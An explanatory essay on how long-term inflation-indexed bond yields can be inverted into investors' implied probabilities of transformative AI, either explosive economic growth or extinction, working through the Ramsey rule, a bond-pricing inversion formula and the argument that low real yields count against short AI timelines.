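# Inverting long-term real yields into implied probabilities of transformative AI

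## What a real yield measures and why transformative AI should raise it

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. Over long horizons it depends, among other things, on how much richer people expect to become and how likely they think they are to be alive when the loan comes due. Advanced AI could change both, so several economists have asked whether government bond yields can be used to estimate how likely investors think advanced AI is. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023), a post published on January 10, argued that long-term real rates would be high if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) made the same argument in an academic paper that November.

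### Nominal bonds, indexed bonds and maturity

An ordinary government bond is nominal, meaning it pays fixed sums of money. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity, the date of the final repayment. If a ten-year nominal bond yields 4% and prices rise by 2.5% a year, the buyer's purchasing power grows by about 1.5% a year, which is the real yield. The buyer does not know future inflation, so anyone who wants a nominal bond's real yield has to guess what inflation investors expect. These guesses can differ a lot. Chow and colleagues give an example from September 2023, when a simple statistical model would have projected the past year's 3.7% US inflation forward, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

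Inflation-indexed bonds remove most of this guesswork. The United States has issued them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, they have terms of 5, 10 or 30 years and pay a fixed rate of interest every six months on a principal that rises and falls with inflation. If consumer prices rise by 3%, the principal on $1,000 of TIPS with a 2% interest rate becomes $1,030 and the interest rises from $20 a year to $20.60, so both keep their purchasing power. At maturity the holder receives the adjusted principal or the original $1,000, whichever is larger. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real yield that anyone can observe in the market. It also includes a term premium (the extra yield investors demand for holding a long bond instead of rolling over short ones), and TIPS trade less easily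 than ordinary Treasuries, but Chow and colleagues think these distortions are probably small next to the errors in estimating expected inflation.

Most bonds, TIPS included, pay interest along the way, and these payments are called coupons. A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at maturity. If a bond that pays one unit of consumption in T years costs P today, its yield is

y = P^(−1/T) − 1,

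which is the definition that Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use. A 30-year real zero-coupon bond that costs 0.55 yields 2%, and one that costs 0.41 yields 3%. A higher yield and a lower price are the same fact in two forms.

For questions about AI, a zero-coupon bond is more useful than a coupon bond because its price reflects how investors today value consumption at a single future date. The price of a 30-year coupon bond also reflects 59 earlier payment dates, some of which may fall before AI has changed anything. The Treasury issues TIPS only with particular maturities and coupons, so Gürkaynak, Sack and Wright estimate a smooth real yield curve (the yield at each maturity) from traded TIPS, and researchers read zero-coupon yields off that curve.

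### Consumption smoothing and the Ramsey rule

Real yields respond to expectations about the future because people try to keep their standard of living steady over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. A household that expects its income to triple next year would rather borrow than save, since its savings would become available when it needs them least. If every household expects the same, they all want to borrow, and the real rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

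This reasoning also appears outside the debate about AI risk. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, quote a speech by the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who said that household saving could fall as people come to expect stronger wage growth, putting upward pressure on interest rates. Barr also said that firms would demand more capital in order to use the technology.

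The Ramsey rule puts consumption smoothing into one line:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ (rho) is the rate of time preference and γ (gamma) measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer.

The rule can be derived from a loan of one unit of consumption for a year. A unit next year is worth less to the lender than a unit today, because time preference divides its value by 1 + ρ and growing richer divides it by (1 + g)^γ. The loan is just worth making when the repayment offsets both, so 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. For small rates, this gives r ≈ ρ + γg, which is exact if the rates compound continuously.

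Time preference includes both caring less about consumption simply because it comes later and allowing for the chance of dying before enjoying it.

γ needs a little more care. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra unit half as much as before; if γ is 2, a quarter as much. A person with a high γ dislikes uneven consumption and will lend against a much richer future only at a high rate. The inverse of γ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, "the elasticity" for short: how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. Economists usually set the elasticity somewhere between 0.2 and 2, according to Chow and colleagues, which puts γ anywhere from 5 down to 0.5. (A reader who goes back to the sources should watch the symbols, because the January 2023 post writes σ for γ and the November paper writes σ for the elasticity.)

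In the standard example, which comes from the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set γ to 1 and ρ to 1%. With growth of 2% a year, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. With growth of 30% a year, it is 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%. (The exact product, 1.01 × 1.30, gives 31.3%.) Real rates in the data they examine never rose above 5%. A 30-year zero-coupon bond that pays one dollar of consumption costs 41 cents at a 3% yield and about three hundredths of a cent at 31%. If γ is 2, the same two growth rates give real rates of 5% and 61%.

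The rule applies to long horizons. Over a few years, higher real rates can accompany slower growth, because a central bank that raises rates slows spending. This effect fades as prices and wages adjust, so Chow and colleagues use yields at ten years and beyond.

Most of the literature starts from the simple rule, but some of it rejects the rule, and not every economist expects AI to raise real rates even in the long run. Chow and colleagues find across several families of models that growth raises the real rate as long as it lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption. Growth might not lower that value if people care only about how much they consume relative to others, or if a stream of new goods keeps extra spending as valuable as ever. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) disputes the prediction more directly, with a model in which investors differ from one another and the safe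 rate falls while growth accelerates. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, also expects low rates, but because he thinks AI will hold down inflation and let the central bank keep policy easier.

### Why extinction moves the yield in the same direction

The chances of death and of extinction both enter through ρ. A bond that matures after everyone is dead is useless to its owner, so a lender who thinks extinction is possible wants a higher return if humanity survives.

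Suppose growth is 2%, γ is 1 and time preference without any extinction risk is 1%, so the real rate is 3%. If investors come to believe that humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year, a one-year loan is worth something to the lender in only 98 cases out of 100. The lender then needs a rate of about 5.1% (1.03 ÷ 0.98 − 1) to be as well off as before. The Ramsey rule gives nearly the same rate, since ρ rises from 1% to 3% and r from 3% to 5%. But r would also be 5% if nobody feared extinction and investors expected growth of 4%, so an observer cannot tell from the rate alone which belief produced it.

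Andrews and Farboodi consider two extreme cases in which an extra unit of consumption has no value. One is extinction, which leaves nobody to consume it, and the other is a society so rich that everyone can consume without constraint. A higher probability of either outcome lowers the price of a long bond and raises its yield, even though investors would prefer the second.

Fear of a catastrophe that leaves most people alive but poor, such as a war or a depression, lowers real yields. A safe bond would pay out just when its owner needed the money, so people save more as a precaution. More uncertainty about future consumption has the same effect, even if the average forecast doesn't change. So while fear of extinction from AI should raise yields, a belief that AI will impoverish many people without killing them could lower yields.

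The evidence for the extinction channel is thin. Chow and colleagues looked for studies of real rates and existential risk and found essentially none, and the evidence they regard as the best available concerns individuals. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy lengthened people's lives, and those who benefited saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment there, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about their life expectancy, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people who expect to die sooner save and invest less, but they are not evidence about bond prices, because a few people's saving does not move a national interest rate.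 The effect of expected extinction on saving could also be larger than in these studies, because someone who expects only their own early death may still save for their children, and extinction would remove that motive.

Real yields do not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in an appendix to the January 2023 post that share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction makes shares worthless. Rapid growth may raise profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so the net effect could go either way. In the simplest case, where dividends grow forever at the same rate as consumption, a share is worth 1 ÷ (r − g) times its dividend. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, that multiple is 100 whether growth is 2% or 30%, because the higher discount rate exactly cancels the higher growth. With γ = 2, the same rise in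 growth reduces the multiple from about 33 to about 3. The company that develops the technology may also not be listed on any exchange. A real bond pays the same amount whatever happens to profits, so the main thing its price can reflect is the value of future consumption.

### What counts as transformative AI

"Transformative AI" began as a loose term for AI that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A calculation with yields needs a definition tied to numbers, so Chow and colleagues split the term into two cases: aligned AI that causes world GDP to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI that causes human extinction.

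The 30% figure comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. That is ten times the recent rate of about 3%. At 3%, the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*), and at 30% it would double every two or three. The factor of ten follows a historical pattern in Davidson's data, where growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An earlier draft report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used a slightly lower threshold for transformative AI, 20% to 30%. Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain" and estimated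 at least a 10% probability that advanced AI would cause it this century.

AI could raise world growth to 10% a year, which would double the economy about every seven years and be extraordinary by any historical standard, without counting as transformative under this definition. The Ramsey rule with the same γ and ρ would then put the real rate at 11%. Yields could therefore rise a long way because investors expect AI to be very important, even if they don't expect it to be transformative. The rule also depends on growth in consumption rather than output, so growth that went entirely into building more factories and data centres would not raise the real rate through this channel until people began to consume the proceeds.

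The figures of 3% and 31% also assume that everyone knows in advance how fast the economy will grow. Real investors do not know whether transformative AI will arrive, when, or in which of its two forms, so at most they can assign probabilities to these outcomes. We therefore need to find what probability of transformative AI by a given date fits the real yield that investors accept today. This requires averaging the values of a bond's future payment across the possible outcomes, not averaging the rates. A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore does not imply a yield of 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 31% = 5.8%.

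## How a yield is converted into a probability

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that humanity will go extinct next year, and that their incomes will otherwise stay the same. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish show in their January 2023 post that the real interest rate would then have to be 100%. Lenders would demand $20 next year for $10 today, because they would have only a 50% chance of being repaid. Someone who saw this rate, and knew it would be zero without the fear of extinction, could infer the probability from bond prices. A claim on one dollar next year would cost 50 cents instead of a dollar, so the probability of extinction must be one half. The general method compares two bond prices in the same way, but it also has to account for longer maturities and the possibility that AI makes people rich instead of killing them.

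### The stochastic discount factor

An asset's price depends on how much it pays in each possible future and on how much people value consumption there. Economists express the second part as a stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state, before allowing for how likely that state is. The price P is the average of M times the payoff, where each state counts in proportion to its probability:

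P = E[M × payoff]

Suppose there are two equally likely futures, a rich one in which M is 0.2 and a poor one in which M is 0.8. A safe bond pays one unit in both, so its price is E[M] = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A share that pays 2 units in the rich future and 0.5 in the poor one costs only 0.4, even though it pays more on average, because it pays most when people need it least. Andrews and Farboodi note that the pricing rule requires only that nobody can make a riskless profit from nothing.

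Linking M to economic growth takes more. The usual step is to assume a single investor with power utility, the preferences behind the Ramsey rule, under which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. Then

M = e^(−ρT) × (C_T ÷ C_0)^(−γ)

if people are alive at date T, and M = 0 if they are not. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, M for a date 30 years away is 0.41, the same as the price of a 30-year bond at a 3% yield.

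### The inversion formula

Let p be the probability that transformative AI has arrived by the time the bond matures, T years from now. Call the average value of M in the futures without transformative AI A. In the futures with it, the average is m × A, where m is the relative marginal utility: the value of a unit of consumption at maturity if transformative AI has arrived, divided by its value if it has not. If AI has made people ten times richer than they would otherwise have been, and γ is 1, then m is 0.1. After extinction m is 0. The bond price averages over both kinds of future:

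P = (1 − p)A + pmA = A[1 − p(1 − m)]

If investors gave transformative AI no probability, the bond would cost A. The yield at that price is the baseline yield, y₀. With continuous compounding, A = e^(−y₀T) and the observed price is P = e^(−yT). Dividing the second by the first leaves only the gap between the two yields, which is the AI component, Δ = y − y₀:

e^(−ΔT) = 1 − p(1 − m)

Taking logarithms gives the effect of a belief on the yield:

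Δ = −(1/T) ln[1 − p(1 − m)]

Solving for p gives the belief that fits a yield:

p = (1 − e^(−ΔT)) ÷ (1 − m)

The extinction case is the simplest, because m = 0 and the denominator disappears. An AI component of one percentage point on a 30-year bond then implies p = 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. The same component on a 10-year bond implies 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. A reader can check the first figure against the 30-year bond prices given earlier, 0.55 at a 2% yield and 0.41 at 3%. The second price is about a quarter lower because investors expect the bond to be worthless in about a quarter of all futures. (The exact answer from these prices is 25.4%. Those yields compound annually, which makes the gap between them slightly smaller than a full point of continuously compounded yield.)

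The two probabilities can describe the same belief, even though they look very different. If the arrival rate is constant and m is 0, the chance of no transformative AI within T years is e^(−arrival rate × T), and Δ equals the arrival rate at every maturity. A Δ of one percentage point therefore implies about a 1% chance of arrival each year, or 9.5% over ten years and 26% over thirty.

### The smallest probability and the largest yield

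Extinction (m = 0) gives the lowest probability that fits a given Δ. As m rises towards 1, the denominator in the formula shrinks and p grows. With a one-point component on a 30-year bond, p is 26% if m is 0, 29% if m is 0.1 and 52% if m is 0.5. At m = 0.8 the formula returns 130%, so no probability fits, because even if everyone were certain of AI with that m, it could raise the yield by only 0.74 points. Anyone who sees a one-point component and believes m is 0.8 has to conclude that something else has pushed up the yield.

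For 26% to be a true minimum, m must not be negative. This is a safe condition, because a negative m would mean that people would pay to avoid receiving consumption. Textbook theory usually rules out zero as well, because an investor could then get a claim on future consumption for nothing. Andrews and Farboodi answer that such a claim is worth nothing if it pays only after extinction, or only in a society where everyone already has all they could want. They therefore rule out only negative values.

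The same reasoning limits the AI component of the yield. For a given p, this component is largest when m is 0, where it equals −ln(1 − p) ÷ T. A 10% chance of transformative AI within 30 years can therefore raise the 30-year yield by at most 0.35 percentage points, whether investors expect growth of 30% a year, 300% a year or extinction.

Futures with transformative AI contribute little to the bond's price. If there is a 50% chance of AI that makes people ten times richer, and γ is 1, the futures with AI contribute 0.05A to the price and the futures without it contribute 0.5A, or 91% of the total. A bigger AI boom can remove only the remaining 9%, because it doesn't change the bond's value in the futures without AI.

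The ceiling explains why the real rate in the Chow and colleagues post depends so little on whether the AI is aligned. They assumed a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052, or roughly 63% over 30 years. Their model gave a real rate of 2.8% without AI. With AI, and a 15% chance that it would be unaligned, the 30-year rate was 5.9%. Varying that chance from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The 6.3% is the ceiling, because −ln(1 − 0.63) ÷ 30 is a little over 3.3 points, which raises an annually compounded rate from 2.8% to 6.3%. Even with no chance of unaligned AI, growth of 30% a year had raised the rate to 5.8%.

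### Why average growth gives the wrong answer

Putting average expected growth into the Ramsey rule overstates how much a chance of explosive growth raises the yield. If there is a 10% chance that growth will be 30% a year from now on and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%, average growth is 4.8%. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, this gives the mistaken rate of 5.8% mentioned earlier, which is 2.8 points above the 3% yield if growth were certain to stay at 2%. The correct price of a 30-year bond is 0.9 × e^(−0.9) + 0.1 × e^(−9.3), or 0.366, so the yield is 3.35% and the chance of explosive growth adds 0.35 points.

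| Probability of transformative AI by maturity | Largest possible rise in the 10-year yield | Largest possible rise in the 30-year yield | Rise according to average growth in the Ramsey rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points | 0.28 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points | 2.8 points |
| 25% | 2.88 points | 0.96 points | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 6.93 points | 2.31 points | 14.0 points |

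The last column assumes γ = 1 and growth of either 2% or 30% from today. Using the shortcut in reverse, to infer a probability from a yield, may greatly understate the probability investors assign to transformative AI. If AI accounts for one percentage point of the yield, the shortcut gives a probability of 3.6%, while the formula gives at least 26%.

The shortcut is much more accurate over short periods. For a one-year loan, the same 10% chance of 30% growth gives a rate of 5.3%, close to the shortcut's 5.8%. One year of explosive growth makes people only 27% richer than they would otherwise have been, so they still care about being repaid. After 30 years, they would be more than 1,000 times richer, and the repayment would mean almost nothing to them.

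Economists do have a standard correction for uncertainty, but it does not work here either. If growth follows a lognormal distribution (roughly, a bell curve), then according to the November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ² × Var

where Var is the variance of growth. The last term lowers the rate because poor futures count for more than rich ones. When investors are unsure about a growth rate that will last, as in a simplified model by Andrews and Farboodi, the deduction also gets larger with the horizon. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the 10% example would give a 30-year yield of about −4.8%. It has this effect because it includes a 28% chance that the economy shrinks year after year, which nobody in the example expects. The uncertainty about explosive growth is nearly all on one side, so it is better to list the outcomes and average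 their values of M.

### Investors' beliefs and risk-neutral probabilities

Chow and colleagues use a close relative of the inversion formula for a different purpose. To remove credit risk from government bonds, they estimate the probability of default as

P(default) = 1 − exp[−S × T ÷ (1 − R)]

where S is the annual cost of insuring the bond and R is the share of their money that investors recover after a default, which they set at 60%. If insurance costs 1% a year, the probability of default within ten years is 22%. Recovery plays much the same part here as m does in the AI formula, and the two formulas agree exactly when both are 0. But the credit formula gives what economists call a risk-neutral probability, which is not the same as what investors believe. Governments tend to default in bad times, when money is especially valuable, so investors will pay more for the insurance than the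 frequency of defaults alone would justify. The formula counts this extra payment as a higher probability.

A risk-neutral probability is an investor's actual probability after weighting each future by how much people value consumption in it. For transformative AI, it is

q = pm ÷ [1 − p(1 − m)]

A contract that pays one unit of consumption at the bond's maturity, but only if transformative AI has arrived, would cost a fraction q of the bond's price. Investors who believe p is 50% and m is 0.1 would pay 9% of the bond's price for it. If the AI in question causes extinction, they would pay nothing, even if they were almost sure it was coming.

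Chow and colleagues are referring to the same weighting when they write that, under uncertainty, the real rate reflects expected growth "over the risk-neutral measure". In the one-year loan above, the weighting lowers the probability of explosive growth from 10% to 8% and expected growth from 4.8% to 4.2%, which gives the correct rate of 5.3%. At 30 years, it lowers the probability from 10% to less than 0.01%.

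The inversion formula returns p rather than the weighted probability q, because m already includes the weighting and dividing by 1 − m removes it. The result is an estimate of what investors actually believe only if the value of m is right. It reflects the beliefs of investors as a group, with wealthy people counting for more because they trade more.

### The assumptions

The formula treats the market as one representative investor. This is legitimate if people can insure each other against every risk, since they would then trade until they all placed the same value on consumption in each future. Real markets do not offer such complete insurance, but some departures from it leave the result unchanged. In a benchmark case that Chow and colleagues take from the economist Werning, people save more because they cannot insure their own incomes. This lowers the baseline and the observed yield by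 the same constant, which drops out of Δ. Other departures can change the result greatly. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. Applying the inversion formula to yields in that economy would give a negative probability.

The formula holds for any preferences, not just power utility, as long as m describes them correctly. Power utility is one way to calculate m from a forecast of consumption, and a different theory of what people value would give a different m.

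The bond must also be safe, meaning it pays in full whether or not transformative AI arrives. If investors expected the government to repay only half its debt after an AI boom, the bond would be worth half as much in those futures, and the formula would need m ÷ 2 in place of m. AI could also make government debt safer by increasing tax revenue. The yield might then fall because investors worry less about default, even though they value future consumption the same as before.

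Finally, the arrival of AI must be independent of other risks to consumption. Otherwise the futures without AI would not look like the baseline. Suppose investors think that if transformative AI fails to arrive, the collapse of an investment boom will leave growth half a point lower than if nobody had ever expected AI. With γ at 1, this lowers the 30-year yield by half a point. A 26% chance of extinction raises it by a full point, so the observer sees a net rise of only half a point and infers a probability of 14%. Andrews and Farboodi also make independence assumptions and say that they are unlikely to hold exactly. For instance, more capable AI would probably bring both faster growth and an earlier date after which bonds no longer matter.

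### What the yield leaves open

Even if every assumption holds, an observed yield is one number, and the calculation needs three others that it does not contain.

The baseline yield has to be estimated, because nobody can observe a bond market in which investors have never heard of AI. On a 30-year bond, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the baseline changes the implied probability by two to three percentage points. Theory alone is not accurate enough to supply the baseline. The model in Chow and colleagues' post gave a yield of 2.8% without AI, but the actual 30-year yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Taken literally, those two figures make Δ equal to −1.2 points and the probability of extinction −43%. Chow and colleagues instead relied on the difference between their model's predictions with and without AI, and wrote that exact market probabilities could not be recovered.

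The second is m. Given a baseline, the bond price determines only the product p(1 − m). For a one-point component at 30 years, this product is 0.26, which is consistent with either a 26% chance of extinction or a 52% chance of AI that halves the value of an extra unit of consumption. The right value of m depends on γ and on how long before the bond's maturity AI arrives.

The third is how the probability of transformative AI is divided between extinction and growth. If s is the share of extinction, then m is (1 − s) times its value in the growth case. When growth would make people enormously richer, m is close to 0 for any s, so the implied probability hardly depends on the division, and the yield gives almost no information about it. The division matters more when m is 0.5 in the growth case. A one-point component on a 30-year bond then implies a probability of 52% if AI is certain to be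 aligned and 35% if extinction accounts for half the risk.

Comparing the prices of two assets that pay on the same date, such as an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-indexed one, can help a little. Andrews and Farboodi show that the probability of futures in which consumption has no value cancels out of the ratio between the two prices. A greater fear of extinction lowers both prices by the same proportion. So if the ratio changes, at least some of the change in beliefs must concern futures in which people are alive and still want to consume more. This comparison cannot distinguish extinction from unlimited abundance, because M is zero in both.

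## The view that low yields rule out short AI timelines

An observer who doesn't know the baseline yield exactly can still learn something from the market yield if a belief about AI implies a much higher one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish relied on such gaps in their January 2023 post. They took published forecasts of transformative AI, worked out what real yield investors would demand if they shared each forecast, and compared the results with actual yields. For the shorter timelines, the gap was so large that they concluded investors either think transformative AI is a long way off or are making a very expensive mistake.

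Yields were low in every market the post examined. The 30-year US real yield averaged 0.7% over 2022. It was below zero in March and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. A buyer who holds that bond to maturity gets back only about 30% of the purchasing power they paid for it. Someone who expected to be either dead or very rich by then would have little reason to buy it.

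### The model and its inputs

The model in the post uses the pricing rule with power utility and moves forward one year at a time. Transformative AI has some probability of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct and an 85% chance that the economy grows 30% a year from then on. Until then, the economy grows 1.8% a year. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the yield without AI is 1.01 × 1.018 − 1, or 2.8%, at every maturity.

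The yearly arrival probabilities of 2%, 3% and then 4% are a smoothed version of a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Chow and colleagues report Cotra's median date as 2040, while the smoothed version reaches a 50% chance around 2045, so if anything the smoothing makes the forecast slightly later. The 15% chance of extinction is the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

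These inputs produce the 30-year yields given earlier. The overall yield is 5.9%, 3.1 points higher than without AI. The yield is 5.8% if AI is certain to be aligned and 6.3% if it is certain to be unaligned.

A reader can check the 6.3% by hand. After seven years at 2%, seven at 3% and sixteen at 4%, the probability that AI has not arrived is 0.98^7 × 0.97^7 × 0.96^16, or about 0.37. If AI always causes extinction, the yield is then

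1.028 ÷ 0.37^(1/30) − 1 = 6.3%.

In the aligned case, the bond keeps some value after AI arrives. If growth speeds up only in the bond's final year, people end up 28% richer than otherwise, and a unit of consumption is worth 78% as much to them. If it speeds up ten years before maturity, they end up more than eleven times as rich, and the unit is worth 9% as much. Weighting these values by the probability of each arrival year adds about 0.06 to the 0.37 and lowers the yield to just under 5.8%. Nearly all of the 0.06 comes from arrivals in about the last decade of the bond's life.

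### Reading the model backwards

The model calculates yields from investors' beliefs. To infer those beliefs from yields, one assumes a forecast, calculates the yield it implies, and rejects the forecast if actual yields are far from it. This can rule out some forecasts but can't identify the one investors hold, because many combinations of dates and probabilities imply the same yield.

Chow and colleagues used the Future Fund's central estimate of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, along with its lower and upper thresholds of 10% and 45%. The upper threshold roughly matches the Cotra inputs above. They also used two much shorter timelines, one with a 50% chance by 2032 and the other with a 50% chance by 2027. Both keep the same yearly probability in every year afterwards.

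| Forecast | Implied probability by 2052 | Rise in the 30-year yield | Yield without AI that would fit an observed 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points | 1.1% |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points | 0.5% |
| 45% by 2043 | 63% | about 3 points | about −1.5% |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points | −4.9% |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | −11.4% |

The rises come from the post, and the last column subtracts each of them from the 30-year US yield at the end of 2022. The argument is strongest against short timelines. Anyone who thinks investors expected a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 has to believe that, without AI, they would have lent to the US government for 30 years while losing nearly 5% of their purchasing power every year. Even the British bond of 2021 yielded far more than that. The argument is much weaker against a 10% chance by 2043, because a real yield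 of 1.1% without AI would be quite ordinary.

The model's yield without AI is higher than the actual yield, which the authors attribute to the model's simplicity. Working with differences also protects the argument from this gap. An error of about one percentage point in the baseline matters a great deal in the first two rows of the table and very little in the last two.

The bottom rows do depend on the chance of AI arriving after the first few years, though. A 50% chance by 2027 cannot by itself raise a 30-year yield by 13 points. If AI could not arrive after 2027, half of all futures would be unaffected, and an annually compounded 30-year yield could rise by at most about 2.4 points. The rest of the 13 points comes from assuming that AI remains just as likely to arrive in each later year, which leaves only one future in 64 without it by 2052. Some people with short timelines reject this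 assumption and may think that AI will either succeed soon or run into an obstacle that takes decades to overcome. With a 50% chance by 2032 but only a 75% chance by 2052, AI could add at most about 4.9 points to the 30-year yield, compared with 6.5 in the table.

The ten-year yield is a better test of a ten-year timeline because it doesn't depend on beliefs about the 2040s. With the post's inputs, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would raise the ten-year yield by about 5 percentage points. That yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the baseline would have had to be about −3.4%. This is less extreme than the figure from the 30-year bond, but still hard to believe. The conclusion about short timelines therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that the yearly probability stays constant.

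Allowing for bad economic outcomes does not reconcile short timelines with low yields either. Chow and colleagues tested this by assuming a 20% chance that growth would stop permanently by 2053. A safe bond is worth more in those futures, since people are poorer than they expected and have no AI boom ahead of them. This assumption reduced the effect of the Cotra forecast on the 30-year yield from about 3 percentage points to 2.1. They considered this a severe test because they thought a 20% chance of stagnation was higher than realistic.

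### What the authors concluded from the model

The post's conclusions get weaker as the horizon gets longer. Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI in the very near term, say within ten years, meaning that investors gave it a very low probability. They also thought the results strongly suggested that markets did not expect any timeline as short as Cotra's. For horizons of 30 to 50 years, they said only that investors did not seem to consider transformative AI particularly likely. They gave no numbers for these probabilities and said nobody could recover exact ones from yields.

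All of this concerns what investors believe, so it is evidence about when AI will arrive only if investors are well informed. The authors called their argument the best "outside view" evidence on AI timelines then available, meaning evidence from general regularities instead of a detailed account of how the technology will develop. But they also called it one model among several that a forecaster should consider, so they meant it to shift forecasters' estimates without replacing their other evidence.

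The argument also did not contradict most experts of the time. The November 2023 paper cites two surveys, of 352 and 738 machine learning researchers, in which the median forecast for when AI would outperform humans at every task was around 2060. In a third survey, the median economist gave a date after 2070. Low yields conflicted mainly with the forecasts of the smaller group who expected transformative AI within a decade or two.

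### The forecast from past growth

The post also contains a cruder calculation that does not use the model. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, using data from the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991 and Australia since 1995. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth. On a straight line fitted to the data, a ten-year real yield of 1.6%, the US figure at the end of 2022, corresponds to average growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade. Britain's ten-year yield of −0.2% corresponds to growth of 0.7%. Neither figure is consistent with AI causing explosive economic growth within the decade.

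This comparison has the advantage of not requiring a choice of γ or ρ. But the authors said that drawing a forecast from it meant taking the regression "far too seriously", and their caution is justified. The ten-year periods overlap, so the growth that followed the 2005 yield is mostly the same growth that followed the 2006 yield. The four economies also tend to boom and slump together, so the graph has far fewer independent observations than points. Nor does the correlation show that expected growth caused the higher yields.

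The regression also can't distinguish between the outcomes that matter most for AI, prosperity and extinction. It links yields only to growth, so if yields were high because investors feared extinction, it would forecast high growth. Low yields do count against both outcomes, but the case against extinction depends on the theoretical assumption that fear of it would raise yields, which the data don't test.

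The regression also cannot identify a small probability of very high growth, because it produces only one number. A forecast of 2.6% could mean that investors are sure of growth close to 2.6%, or that they give a 2% chance to growth of 30% and otherwise expect 2%, since the average is the same. The regression also assumes that the relationship between yields and growth is linear, even at very high growth rates. The two forecasts above imply that each extra point of yield goes with roughly one extra point of growth, so growth of 30% would go with a yield of nearly 28%, but no real yield in the data passed 5%.

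Later versions of the paper do more to show that expected growth raises real rates, which the whole argument requires. In the November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues compared changes in long-term growth forecasts with changes in real yields. They also used surprises in patenting, which change growth expectations for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. Because few countries have inflation-linked bonds, they estimated real yields in 89 countries over about 30 years by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from nominal yields. With all of these methods, they found that long-term real rates were higher when people expected faster growth.

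Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version of the paper, now called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, as finding that medium-term real rates are higher across countries when growth is higher, for both expected growth and the growth that followed. Other economists had found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the difference to the earlier studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, other estimates of expected inflation, or both. The finding gives the consumption-smoothing argument some empirical support, but it comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, so applying the argument to growth of 30% a year still depends on the model.

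### Why investors might know better than forecasters

Under the efficient market hypothesis, the price of an asset already reflects all public information about it, so nobody should expect to make money systematically by trading on that information. Chow and colleagues think a price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody can tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. Anyone who could tell would trade on it until the price moved.

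If markets were wrong about AI, investors who recognized the mistake could make a lot of money. A 30-year zero-coupon bond with a yield of 1.6% costs 62 cents for each dollar of future consumption. If investors suddenly adopted the Cotra forecast and the yield rose by 3.1 points, the price would fall to 25 cents, and anyone who had bet against the bond would make a large profit. The post also estimates the effect on the roughly $17 trillion of privately held Treasury debt, whose price falls by about 4% for each one-point rise in yields. A three-point rise would wipe out about $2 trillion, and slightly more than half of that would come from bonds with over ten years to run, which the post rounds down to $1 trillion. It considers it unlikely that sophisticated investors would ignore a mispricing of that size, which would also affect shares, property and every other asset that people value using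 interest rates.

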